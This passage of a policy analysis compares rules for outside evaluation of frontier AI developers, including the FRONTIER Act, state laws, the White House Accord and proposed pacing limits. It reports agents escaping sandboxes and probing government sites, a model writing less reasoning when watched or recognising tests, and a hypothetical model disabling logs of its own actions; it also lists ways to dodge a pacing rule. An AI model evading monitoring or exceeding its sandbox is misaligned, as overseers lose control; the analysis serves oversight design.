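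The EU's Code addresses the problem more directly by requiring signatories to review whether their framework is adequate for the risks, as well as whether they have followed it, at least once a year after releasing a model. They must also keep the framework "state-of-the-art", a vague but external standard. But each company carries out its own review. The Code's outside evaluators test models, and the Illinois auditor examines how the company runs itself, so a developer subject to both could have two sets of outsiders without either having to decide whether the developer's thresholds were too high. In Europe, the AI Office could still take up that question.

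### Attempts to override state law

The three state laws are similar enough that Davis Wright Tremaine considers them a de facto national standard. Whether they last depends partly on federal preemption, under which valid federal law overrides conflicting state law. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge such laws in court, and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for certain federal broadband funds.

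The White House followed in March 2026 with a framework for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In July the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a proposed policy statement, under which federal rules would override conflicting state laws like Colorado's AI Act. None of these measures is a statute (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026). Alan Butler, head of the privacy group EPIC, argues that neither the president nor the commission can cancel a state law on their own authority.

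A lawsuit can affect an AI law even without a ruling. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department both sued over Colorado's 2024 AI Act, and the state replaced it in May 2026 before any court ruled. EPIC complained that the new version removed many safety and testing requirements. Colorado's act differed from the three frontier AI laws, but other states may conclude that defending an AI law is expensive.

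Congress could settle whether states may impose new audit duties on AI developers. A House bill, the FRONTIER Act, would originally have barred them from doing so, but one of its sponsors proposed in November to let more protective state laws stand. The full text of that revision has not been published, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Democrats won both chambers in November's elections, and Lau, Frame and colleagues think states may still move faster than Congress (*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026).

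If the federal government adopts rules on audits and incident reporting that are at least as strict as Illinois's, the state can let developers comply by following the federal rules instead. This would spare companies a second audit.

### The White House Accord

The federal government's arrangements with developers are voluntary. On 2 June 2026, Trump signed an executive order under which agencies would get early access to advanced models. The order requests access about a month before release, down from 90 days in an earlier draft, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). Three months later, the framework for these reviews was still not public. A coalition letter published by the advocacy group ARI (2026) urged Trump to release it.

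On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* reports that Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the meeting but did not sign. The document is one page long and commits each company to four layers of control:

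1. Internal controls monitor the capabilities and alignment of models during training and deployment, and keep them from hacking other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended".
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and ensures that the company deals with what they find.

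This goes further than the state laws in some ways. It explicitly covers training, and it commits all six companies to an outside check more than a year before the Illinois audit begins. It also gives the evaluator a route to the board, as Charnock and colleagues recommended. But the company decides how its controls are intended to operate. If it intends to monitor only half of its agents' activity and does so, the controls are working as intended. The third layer has the same weakness as an audit against a company's own framework.

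The signatories also promised to meet regularly to agree on standards and best practices. These could eventually provide a common basis for judging the companies, although the companies would be writing them. Business Standard's *US AI accord* observes that, for now, the Accord does not create a government-appointed auditor or specify a single method of testing.

The Accord is not a law, and the published commitments contain no deadline, penalty or complaints procedure. They do not specify what the auditor may see or whether the results will be made public. If a company appointed a friendly consultant, or nobody at all, the government could not use the Accord to force a change. Trump called the Accord "morally binding". According to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), the text leaves open the possibility that the steps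 will later become law and commits the companies to carrying them out either way.

The promise could still have some indirect legal effect. California prohibits frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about how they manage catastrophic risk, and Illinois will do the same. A company might break those laws by falsely claiming to have an independent auditor, but it would not break them by openly abandoning the Accord.

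### The rules side by side

At the start of December 2026, the EU's rules and California's are in force, while New York's and Illinois' are still to come.

| Rule | Who examines | What they may see | When | Who reads the result | Can anyone stop a release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The Commission or experts it appoints | Documents, the model and source code | When the Commission decides, since August 2026 | The Commission | Yes. It can restrict, withdraw or recall a model, usually after release. |
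| EU Code of Practice | The developer and, with two exceptions, outside evaluators | The model with the fewest safeguards, its reasoning and relevant data, as appropriate | Before release, with 20 business days or more for most tests | The developer and the AI Office; the public may get summaries | The developer. Evaluators have no veto. |
| California SB 53 | The developer | No outside access required | At release, and about every three months for internal use | The public; the state alone for internal use | No |
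| New York RAISE Act | The developer | No outside access required | From January 2027 | The public and the state | No |
| Illinois SB 315 | An independent auditor chosen by the developer | Materials reasonably necessary for the audit | Yearly from 2028 | The public and the state, with redactions | No |
| June 2026 executive order | Federal agencies, if the developer agrees | The model before release | About a month before release | Review framework not public as of September | No. Participation is voluntary. |
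| White House Accord | An external auditor or evaluator | Not specified | Not specified | A committee of the company's board | Only the company |

Under these rules, an outside evaluator probably has the best chance of affecting a release through the EU. If a report under the Code reveals a serious danger, the AI Office should receive it and the Commission can open its own evaluation. This can work only if the developer has hired a capable evaluator and given it enough time, and if the Commission is willing to act against a product that people already use. An auditor in Illinois who found the same danger could describe it in a report, and the developer would then have 30 days to publish a redacted copy.

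## What a binding rule would have to contain

A binding rule would need to ensure that someone with legal power makes a decision based on a third party's findings, early enough to prevent harm. Existing laws rarely do this.

In June 2026, Amodei and Anthropic proposed regulating frontier models much like the Federal Aviation Administration regulates aircraft. Testing and auditing would be mandatory, and the government could block or reverse the release of any model that fell short. In November, Amodei outlined a law based on five principles. The first three are risk assessments, testing and auditing, and embedded evaluators, and the other two concern the pace of development.

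The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) is a full bill that Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced with four colleagues on 23 July. It then went to two House committees, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). If it does not pass before the current Congress ends in early January, its supporters will have to introduce it again.

OpenAI's proposals are less specific. Its June blueprint called for a stronger CAISI, evaluations for severe risks and comparable transparency reports. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) objects that these are a sequence of steps with unstated prerequisites, although they look like a list of duties. OpenAI's 30 November proposal, described earlier, does not name an enforcer.

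The other three proposals differ most in when the government could step in:

| | Anthropic's June framework | Amodei's November principles | FRONTIER Act, as introduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Companies with over $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in AI research spending, for models above 10²⁵ operations | Frontier companies | Strictest duties for companies with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years |
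| When assessments happen | Risk reports at least every six months, plus mandatory tests | Before training or internal deployment, as well as before release | At least every six months, plus extra reports when risks change |
| Who evaluates | An agency or authorised private bodies | An agency or licensed private bodies, some of them embedded | Licensed private bodies that the developer hires |
| What government can block | Deployment | Release, internal training and internal deployment | Development, deployment and internal use |
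| Grounds for blocking | Unacceptable risk | Unacceptable risk | Imminent catastrophic risk |

### Coverage and triggers

A binding rule would have to cover enough companies that dangerous models get examined, without burdening firms that pose little risk. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues for covering large developers instead of particular models. A model's abilities increasingly depend on the software around it and the computing power used to run it, so a threshold based on training alone soon becomes outdated.

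The FRONTIER Act defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, then adds duties as the developer grows. A "large" developer must publish a safety framework and hire an auditor every year to check whether it is following the framework. Only a "very large" developer must also hire a licensed evaluator to judge whether its safeguards are good enough.

A company has to meet both the revenue and the spending tests to count as very large. A new lab that had spent $15 billion on AI but earned only $1 billion would therefore avoid the licensed evaluator, even if its model were the most capable in the world. Anthropic's framework closes this gap by requiring a company to meet only one of its two financial tests. The bill also lets officials raise its thresholds but not lower them. If better methods made a dangerous model possible with less computing power, officials could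 not extend the law to cover it.

The rule also has to specify when an assessment is due. A six-month cycle is too slow on its own, because Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October. The bill partly solves this by requiring the evaluator to file a new report within seven days of concluding that an earlier finding no longer holds. The Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would run the system, could also order an assessment at any time. But neither provision guarantees that anyone outside the company will examine a new model before employees start using it. Amodei's first principle would require a risk assessment by then.

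Serious incidents should also trigger a review, so the definition of an incident matters. According to LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, perhaps partly because the scope of the EU's reporting duty is unclear. The FRONTIER Act's definition includes any "loss of control" of a frontier model, even if nobody dies or is injured. This would probably have covered the Hugging Face attack and given OpenAI 72 hours to report it. However, the bill does not define loss of control, so a company's lawyers could still dispute whether an incident qualifies.

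### Access and the choice of evaluator

Without a legal right of access, an evaluator has to negotiate for every document and interview, and the developer can refuse. The FRONTIER Act would give licensed evaluators timely access to unredacted records, staff, systems and any other information they reasonably need. The developer could impose security rules, but only narrow ones that protect confidential business information. The evaluator would have to describe any important limits in the report. A developer that unlawfully refused access could face a penalty of up to $1 million a day.

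A binding rule would also have to define who qualifies as an evaluator. Under the bill, applicants for a licence must demonstrate their independence from the AI industry and submit a plan explaining their methods. The government must revoke the licence if models the evaluator verified turn out to have inadequate safeguards, unless the evaluator had identified the problem and recommended a sufficient fix. This gives evaluators a reason to be accurate, as the bonus did in Gujarat, although it may take a disaster to reveal a mistake.

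The developer would still choose which licensed evaluator to hire, so it could look for the most lenient one. Anthropic's June framework includes a system for rating and assigning evaluators to prevent this, according to The Decoder. Assignment seems worth adding to any binding rule. If few organisations are qualified, the agency could let a developer reject one candidate over a specific conflict of interest, but not keep rejecting candidates until it finds one it likes.

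The bill requires "ongoing" assessment but does not require evaluators to work at the company. Amodei would require every frontier company to have embedded evaluators, either from the government or from private organisations licensed by it. Being embedded would help evaluators notice problems between formal reports.

### The standard for passing

An evaluator with full access still needs a standard to judge the company against. Under the FRONTIER Act, licensed evaluators assess whether the company's framework and safeguards are adequate, as well as whether the company follows them. Company A in the earlier example, which promised to monitor only half of its agents' activity, could therefore fail even if it kept that promise.

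The bill requires a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. This test compares releasing the model with never releasing it, but often the real alternative is to release it a little later.

Suppose a model would bring $200 billion in benefits and has a 1% chance of causing $10 trillion in harm. The expected harm is

0.01 × $10 trillion = $100 billion,

so the model passes. Now suppose a two-month delay would cost $20 billion and allow the developer to remove nine-tenths of the risk. The delay would prevent $90 billion in expected harm, so waiting would be far better than releasing the model immediately. The bill's standard does not require the developer to wait. A better rule would ask whether any further precaution is worth its cost.

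Estimates of benefits would also come largely from the developer, which has reason to be optimistic. And the chance of a catastrophe is usually so uncertain that an evaluator could honestly put it at 0.1% or 5%. The agency should therefore publish more specific minimum requirements, such as how much agent activity the company must monitor, and use the general comparison only for matters those requirements do not cover.

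The standard must also apply to the policy the company actually follows. thezvi points out that Anthropic wrote a compliance framework for California's SB 53 separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy. A company could keep a cautious policy for the regulator and make its decisions under another. An evaluator should be able to read both and ask staff which one they use.

### The power to stop a model

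If a rule gives no one the power to block a release, a developer can accept every finding and release the model anyway. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce could order a developer to suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use. The order would also cover modified versions of the model and later models trained largely on its outputs, so the developer could not avoid it by making a small change.

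This power applies only when the catastrophic risk is "imminent", which the bill defines as "present or impending". If an evaluator concludes that a model's safeguards are inadequate but that nobody is likely to exploit the weaknesses soon, the developer would have to explain how it intends to respond to the recommendations, and the evaluator would give an opinion on whether the response was adequate. The bill itself does not require the developer to carry out the recommendations, though later regulations could.

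Amodei's test of unacceptable risk would let the government act earlier. Hot Air's hostile article *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026) outlines his November proposal, which would also let the government block internal training and deployment. The June version mentioned only deployment. The change makes sense after the Hugging Face attack, which mainly involved a model OpenAI had no plan to release.

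A power this broad needs an appeal, or officials could use it against companies they dislike. The bill gives the developer a hearing within the Commerce Department, where the Secretary must show adequate evidence for the order. The developer can later challenge a final order in a federal court in Washington, but the order normally stays in force during the case. Otherwise, a developer could keep a dangerous model running by suing.

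Penalties have to be large enough to matter to companies of this size. For a company earning $20 billion a year, or about $55 million a day, a $1 million daily fine is less than 2% of daily revenue. The bill's maximum for defying an emergency order is $10 million a day, or about 18%. A person who deliberately broke such an order could also go to prison for up to ten years, which would probably concern executives more than the fine. Anthropic would link civil penalties to global revenue, so they would not become trivial as a company grew, and would increase them for repeated violations.

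### Protecting staff and informing the public

The FRONTIER Act would let an evaluator interview a developer's employees, but it does not protect them from retaliation for what they say. Anyone can confidentially report a critical safety incident to the government, but an employee who tells an evaluator that monitoring is poor may not be describing such an incident. OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers makes this gap more serious.

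Anthropic's June framework includes whistleblower protection. A useful version would cover anything an employee told a licensed evaluator in good faith, including trade secrets, and would guarantee private interviews. It could also adopt the burden of proof in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a US law on corporate fraud. Under that law, once an employee shows that whistleblowing contributed to a dismissal, the employer must show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. Such a rule would give employers a strong reason to document their case for a dismissal, though it would not settle who was right about the OpenAI dismissals.

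The evaluator also needs to report to someone other than the developer. Under the bill, the government and the developer would receive each assessment at the same time, so the developer could not edit it first. The developer would have 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy. Federal officials could read the unredacted version on request, which the Illinois law does not allow. The Under Secretary could also review redactions that seemed too broad. The bill would not give the evaluator a right to challenge redactions publicly. Adding that right would help if officials were too busy, or too friendly with the developer, to object.

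### One model, from training to release

This hypothetical rule combines the stronger parts of these proposals. It takes its testing period from the EU's Code and its response deadlines from the FRONTIER Act. As Amodei suggests, the agency can block a model before internal use as well as before release. The other dates and the test results are invented.

Before training began, the agency received the developer's risk assessment and assigned an evaluator, whose staff now work in the developer's offices.

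| Day | Developer | Evaluator | Agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Finishes training, keeps the model isolated and supplies a version without refusals | Begins testing | Receives notice |
| 8 | Receives the evaluator's warning | Reports that the model switched off the logs of its own actions in 3 of 50 trials | Receives the same warning |
| 15 | Has moved the logs to a machine the model cannot reach | Runs 300 new trials without a failure | Reviews the results |
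| 18 | Begins internal use | Watches the live monitoring | **Decides** to allow internal use, but without access to model weights |
| 28 | Receives the full report | Reports that the model refuses only 80% of dangerous biology requests | Receives the same report |
| 42 | Responds with a new filter | Tests it | Waits for the evaluator's opinion |
| 49 | Receives the opinion | Reports that 96% of dangerous requests now fail, and considers this adequate | Begins its final review |
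| 58 | Publishes a summary and a redacted report | Explains how the redactions affect the conclusions | Considers any public response |
| 65 | Begins a limited release | Continues monitoring | **Decides** to allow a limited release, and to review it after a month |

The evaluator ran 300 trials on day 15 because 50 would not have been enough. If the model still switched off the logs 6% of the time, 50 trials would have about a 5% chance of showing no failures. With 300 trials and no failures, as in the earlier sampling example, the rate is probably below 1%, at least under the test's conditions.

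The process took just over nine weeks, more than half of it spent responding to the evaluator's report. If the evaluator had found nothing serious, the agency could have decided soon after day 28. The developer could also have saved time by testing its biology safeguards properly before it submitted the model.

The rule must specify what happens if the agency misses a deadline. If silence counted as approval, an understaffed agency might let through the models that were hardest to assess. If it counted as refusal, the agency could block a company without giving a reason. One solution is a single two-week extension, after which the developer could ask a court to order a decision.

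Under the FRONTIER Act, the developer could release this model much sooner, on day 0, if it already had the required framework and registration in place and published a transparency report at the same time. If the evaluator concluded on day 9 that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, the evaluator would have until day 12 to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce. If the Secretary served a provisional order on day 13, the developer would have to comply immediately.

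The developer could request a hearing by day 23, and the Secretary would have until day 53 to rule on it. The provisional order would expire no later than day 58, which could leave only five days to issue a final one. A final order lasts up to 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it. These deadlines are tight for a difficult technical dispute, but they keep a temporary order from becoming a permanent ban. The public would already have had the model for nearly two weeks when the provisional order took effect, and if the developer had published the weights, no order could recall the copies.

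### Rules that favour large companies

*Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that the November proposals were received coolly outside Anthropic. A common suspicion is that Amodei wants to hold back his rivals. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, argues that only established companies can afford the lawyers such rules require.

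The cost of evaluations is unlikely to exclude many serious competitors. If evaluations cost $5 million a year, a company that had spent $1 billion on AI over three years would pay 1.5% of that amount. Startups that build products on other companies' models would not need an evaluation. Delays are a greater concern, because a large company can sell its older models while it waits, and a new company may have nothing else to sell. The agency could help by giving small developers priority for testing.

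Hot Air also published the objection that Anthropic's threshold of 10²⁵ operations is only about 1% of what today's frontier models use. This would be a serious problem if the threshold were the only test, but the published framework also requires large revenue or research spending. The low threshold would therefore mostly bring in more models from big companies, including some that pose little danger. A lighter assessment for models well behind the frontier would reduce this burden.

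Hot Air's other complaint is that Anthropic and its associates would control the evaluators. Hot Air does not show that Anthropic controls them, but some evaluators have personal or commercial ties with developers, as earlier examples showed. Those ties are a good reason for an agency to assign evaluators and enforce strict conflict-of-interest rules, but not for leaving developers to judge themselves.

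### Officials who lack expertise

Amodei concedes that regulators often lack the information to weigh complicated economic trade-offs. Aircraft certification draws on decades of engineering experience and crash investigations, while the science of testing AI is new. An official who does not understand a test result may block a harmless model or approve a dangerous one.

Governments can hire some of this expertise, and AISI has found important weaknesses in leading models. Private evaluators could supply more, while the agency checks samples of their work and makes the final decision. This costs money, and a law that created duties before funding the agency would repeat the mistake that the Institute for Security and Technology found in OpenAI's blueprint.

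Expert officials can still misuse their power. Le Pogam mainly objects that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but never about aligning the officials who would control it. That is unfair to the June essay, which limited the officials' power to specified risks and called for protection against political favouritism. The danger is still real, because the FRONTIER Act gives the final decision to the Secretary of Commerce, a political appointee who must consult the Under Secretary but can ignore the advice.

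Written reasons, appeals and notice to Congress would make it harder to punish a company unfairly. They would do less to stop a Secretary from protecting a favoured company by ignoring an evaluator's warning. To address that, the rule could require the Secretary to publish a decision on every urgent referral within a few days, including the reasons for any decision not to act.

### Trade secrets and compelled inspection

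Compulsory access would worry developers more than today's agreements do, because they could no longer refuse an evaluator they didn't trust. Developers could still use the precautions described earlier, such as supervised devices and narrow redactions, and the FRONTIER Act's confidentiality rules also bind any subcontractors.

The US Constitution limits inspections too. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the Supreme Court held that workplace safety inspectors generally need a warrant if a business refuses them entry, although they don't need the kind of evidence that police would. The Court has made exceptions for a few closely regulated industries, such as firearms dealing. Congress might be able to justify a similar exception for AI, but the courts may not accept it.

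A rule can avoid much of this problem by requiring the developer to give access and penalising it for refusing, so that nobody has to force their way in. The FRONTIER Act takes this approach, and the attorney general could also ask a court to order compliance. A developer might still delay access for a few weeks by going to court. The rule should therefore keep an unexamined model from moving to its next stage during the dispute, which would remove most of the benefit of refusing.

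### Losing ground to China

Chinese developers are close behind American ones and publish many of their models' weights. According to Freedom Bunker, Amodei estimates that US developers are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead. Hot Air argues that Chinese developers will not let Western auditors in, and that American rules would therefore slow only American companies.

A nine-week process would use up a noticeable part of that lead. But the delay would not grow with every model if the developer could train the next one while the agency reviewed the last. Each release would come about nine weeks later than it otherwise would have, and the time between releases could stay the same. Delays to internal use set the developer back more because they can slow the research behind later models, which is one reason to make the first decision quickly, as in the example above.

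Amodei's answer is to slow China by other means. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that he wants to block shipments of chips and chipmaking equipment to China and cut off remote access to data centres. He also wants stronger protection for model weights, which security checks would support, since an American lead is worth little if China can steal the models.

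Another answer is to slow releases but not research. Observer's *Dario Amodei Wants to Pace A.I* (2026) makes this case by comparing AI with new drugs, which companies can study in the laboratory before they sell them. The comparison works fairly well for products that people might misuse, but less well for a model that can escape from the laboratory, as OpenAI's agents did in July.

### State law and liability

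The FRONTIER Act, as introduced, would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers for transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Mollenkamp reported that a June draft from the same sponsors limited this preemption to three years, but the introduced bill sets no end date for it. Supporters of a single national rule can reasonably argue that several overlapping audits would waste the time of scarce evaluators. But if the federal rule proved weak, states could not add new requirements in these areas to strengthen it.

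In a passage quoted by thezvi, Amodei says he wants federal law to be "a floor rather than a ceiling", with states free to go further in most areas. Illinois's option to accept equally strict federal rules shows that a federal floor is compatible with that freedom.

A president who opposes binding rules can veto them. Wiblin calculates in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* that an override would take 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House. Democrats will have 56 senators and at least 259 representatives, according to Lau and colleagues, so they would need 11 more votes in the Senate and up to 31 more in the House. Supporters may have to weaken a bill to get those votes. A weak federal law that allowed stronger state laws would still be an improvement, but one that displaced them could leave the public less protected.

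A developer might also use its compliance as a defence in court. If passing an assessment protected the developer from lawsuits, it would have little reason to fix dangers the assessment missed. Amodei opposes this protection and argues that companies should remain responsible when they fail to take reasonable care. American courts generally treat compliance with a safety regulation as evidence of care, but not as conclusive proof, and an AI law could keep that approach.

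The FRONTIER Act gives developers no such shield, but it does protect evaluators. If a licensed evaluator carelessly approved a model that later caused a catastrophe, victims could not sue the evaluator for negligence. They could sue only over death or serious physical injury, and they would have to prove wilful misconduct. Some protection is probably necessary, since one lawsuit over a billion-dollar disaster could bankrupt a small non-profit. A cap on damages, backed by compulsory insurance, would provide much the same protection while still giving evaluators a financial reason to be careful.

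## Whether oversight reaches developers' structural choices

Outside evaluators have little influence over what frontier AI developers build or how fast they build it. In 2026 OpenAI paused training twice and Anthropic postponed its next large training run, but both companies made these decisions themselves, and the evaluators working with them had no authority over either schedule. Evaluators did get more information about such choices during the year. The power to block those choices would have to come from a law, and some proposed limits would be much easier to check than others.

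### Which choices outsiders can reach

The table shows what each kind of oversight could do about seven structural choices if it worked as intended. Pacing rules, which would limit how fast developers may advance, are still only proposals.

| Structural choice | Release tests | Embedded evaluators | Deployment conditions | Proposed pacing rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| When to start a large training run | None | See, report | None | Stop |
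| How much computing power to buy and use | None | See in part | None | Stop, but only under a cap on computing |
| How far AI builds its own successors | None | See, report | Stop, if they cover internal use | Stop for a set period |
| How to split staff between capability and safety | None | See in part | None | Influence through incentives |
| Whether to use designs that make reasoning harder to inspect | See and report symptoms | See and report, subject to redactions | Stop, if they require that people can monitor the model | Stop, if a threshold requires the same |
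| Whether to publish a model's weights | Report the danger | See, report | Stop | Stop |
| Who owns the company and what investors expect | None | See in part | None | None |

Rules can stop only what someone can see, so the two right-hand columns depend on the embedded evaluators. "Stop" is also accurate only if someone other than the developer enforces the rule, which is rarely true of deployment conditions today.

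Release tests are poor at overseeing structural choices because developers make most of those choices before testing begins. At best, the tests detect a symptom of them. According to 80,000 Hours, testers found that Astra could tell about half the time that it was in a test, and that it wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading. Those results are a warning about the model, but they don't show why OpenAI built it that way or what alternatives the company considered.

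METR's study of Anthropic's research speed is the best example so far of an evaluator examining a structural choice. *When AI builds itself*, which Anthropic published in June, had reported that the company's engineers shipped eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. More code does not necessarily mean better models. METR could use internal data to estimate how much faster the models were improving, but Anthropic then redacted much of the evidence.

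None of the arrangements in the table covers ownership. Anthropic listed its shares on the Nasdaq in November, and they fell below their initial price within weeks. An evaluator with the right access might learn how much the share price affected a decision about safety, but could do nothing about it. Bank regulators have more power over ownership because they can object to a new controlling owner.

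### Three decisions to slow down

On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. It used the pause to harden its research environments, test them with attacks and extend its monitoring. It also kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it trained smaller models to gather "more evidence of alignment before proceeding", according to a statement quoted in Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that many research jobs involving Astra or cybersecurity also remained paused.

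OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributes the pause to the Hugging Face incident and preliminary evidence that Astra might be Critical. According to EdexLive's *OpenAI pauses some frontier AI training as model capabilities accelerate*, Altman said the pause kept a commitment to intervene when capabilities outpace safety work. That commitment was written into the Preparedness Framework, which had required OpenAI to pause development of a model that reached the Critical threshold, Fortune (2026) notes. Fortune adds that the company had never before paused development over safety concerns. So a rule that OpenAI wrote for itself, and was free to change, probably affected its training schedule.

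The government was only informed of the decision. A White House official said that OpenAI had "voluntarily informed" the administration of its plan to delay Astra's release, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Evaluators may have had some informal influence, because two of them were finding weaknesses in OpenAI's internal monitoring just before the company announced that it had expanded that monitoring. But their findings were advisory, and the reasons OpenAI gave for pausing came from its own incident and tests.

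The September pause went further, covering training, evaluation and any use with tools of OpenAI's most capable models. OpenAI's safety case for training had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. On 20 September an agent reached a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and then paused the other work. The pause would last until the company had confirmed that the gap was closed and had attacked the system again itself. It also decided never to resume training the model involved, although the training had already penalised the behaviour correctly (Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026)).

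When one of the safety case's assumptions proved false, OpenAI stopped the activity that depended on it, which is how a safety case ought to work. But OpenAI also wrote the case, found the fault and would decide when the fault was fixed. Public pressure may have contributed to the pause as well. AsiaOne's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced the pause hours after disclosing that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on federal government websites during the summer.

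Two months later OpenAI wrote that the pause had come "at a real competitive cost" and that it often made such decisions without knowing whether other labs had comparable standards. Embedded evaluators at each developer could supply that information. A safety case due before training began would also give them something to check when the developer made its choice. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, by thezvi, reports that OpenAI set out in September how such a case might look, and that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to form a joint standards body by early 2027.

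Anthropic moved pretraining of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, and will wait longer if it is not satisfied with its security by then. Amodei said that no incident or suspected incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic had acted "proactively". Global News' *Anthropic looks to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself, CEO says* reports that the company moved people into security and monitoring and found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Anthropic therefore changed two of the choices in the table at once, the start of a run and the division of staff.

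METR already had a team inside Anthropic by then, and it published its finding about the company's acceleration on 5 November. Anthropic's leaders must have known of it when Amodei announced the delay on 30 November, but nothing public shows that the finding changed their minds. Amodei had been calling for a slower pace since September.

Hot Air reproduces a social media user's less flattering explanation, that Anthropic had missed its schedule and was presenting the delay as a virtue. The user offers no evidence, but an outsider who has only the announcement cannot rule this out. An evaluator with the dated training plan, the bookings for computing time and the record of the decision probably could. The evaluator should also check how Anthropic used its computers during those six weeks. If it used them for more reinforcement learning on an existing model, the delay may have shifted progress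 from one model to another more than it slowed the company overall.

### A wait before a model may help build its successor

Amodei's most specific proposal for slowing AI research is a waiting period set by law. For "perhaps 60 to 90 days initially", a developer could not use a significantly more capable frontier model to improve future ones. An agency could lengthen the period substantially, and narrow exceptions would probably apply to work on alignment, security and safety. Amodei compares the wait to a control rod, which slows the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor.

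Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait for its own models. Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days, and Global News sees the gap as a sign of investor pressure to keep releasing models. Amodei says that Anthropic may lengthen the wait, and that even a short one keeps a new model from immediately starting work on the next generation.

How much a wait slows a developer depends on how useful the new model is. Suppose that building a successor takes 120 days with the old model's help and *T* days with the new one's. During a wait of *w* days the developer carries on with the old model, so the wait adds

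*w* × (1 − *T*/120) days.

The table gives the total time for a modest improvement and for an extreme one. All the figures are invented.

| Length of wait | New model cuts the work to 80 days | New model cuts the work to 12 days |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80 days | 12 days |
| 14 days | 85 days | 25 days |
| 60 days | 100 days | 66 days |
| 90 days | 110 days | 93 days |

If the new model is only moderately better at research, Anthropic's 14-day wait adds less than five days, which the company might hardly notice. If the new model could do the whole job in 12 days, the same wait would double the time, and a 60-day wait would make it more than five times as long. The rule therefore has the most effect when AI research is about to accelerate beyond the control of the people doing it, which fits the comparison with a control rod. It is much less useful against a steady acceleration.

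It also never slows a developer below its pace with the old model. In each row of the table, the successor arrives in less than 120 days. This supports the objection by Andrew Yoon, head of research at the AI safety non-profit CivAI, that the proposed waits are too short. Common Dreams quotes him as saying that nothing Amodei proposes "would stop AI progress from dramatically accelerating from where it is today".

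An evaluator checking the rule would need to know when the rule's time period began, which model did each piece of research, and whether the exceptions were genuine. Most of the evidence would be in logs of requests to the new model, records of which agent submitted which code, and the history of any training data that a model had written. These records can be wrong. At Anthropic, for example, a single setting could change the label on an agent's traffic, so an evaluator would have to test the labels before relying on them.

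Some ways around the rule would not show up in the logs as violations. The new model could write training examples or research advice for the old one, which would then do the forbidden work. A developer could also make several small improvements, none of them "significantly more capable" than the last, or set a model to work before its training had officially finished. The exceptions are also a problem, because a model that finds faults in monitoring software can find faults in training software just as well. An evaluator could pick exempt projects at random and trace whether their results ended up in the next model. This takes continuous access to code and staff, and an evaluator who visited only once a quarter would miss most of the evidence.

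Anthropic's trial could at least show how often these problems arise. Amodei hopes the company's experience will help show lawmakers how pacing might work. For lawmakers to learn from the trial, METR should be able to publish how often Anthropic used the exceptions and whether anyone broke the rule. METR's current agreement may already allow this, since it covers safety practices.

### Limits tied to capability and safeguards

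Amodei would also have an agency set capability thresholds, each with its own safety and security requirements. The agency could block the training or deployment of a model that crossed a threshold without meeting its requirements, even if the model posed no imminent danger. He suggests CAISI as the agency and prefers this approach to a cap on computing power.

A cap would be easier to verify, because chips are physical objects and a large training run uses a great deal of electricity. But it would treat careful and careless developers alike, and developers keep finding ways to get more out of the same computing power. A capability threshold lets a company with good safeguards continue, but somebody has to measure capability early enough to stop the training run. Evaluators would have to test snapshots during the run or predict the result from smaller models, roughly as OpenAI did for itself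 in August.

OpenAI's November proposal is broadly similar to Amodei's plan, and its limits could rise as safety techniques improve and people become more capable. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* says the main difference is who decides. OpenAI relies on an agreement between labs and gives governments no specific role, while Amodei wants a law.

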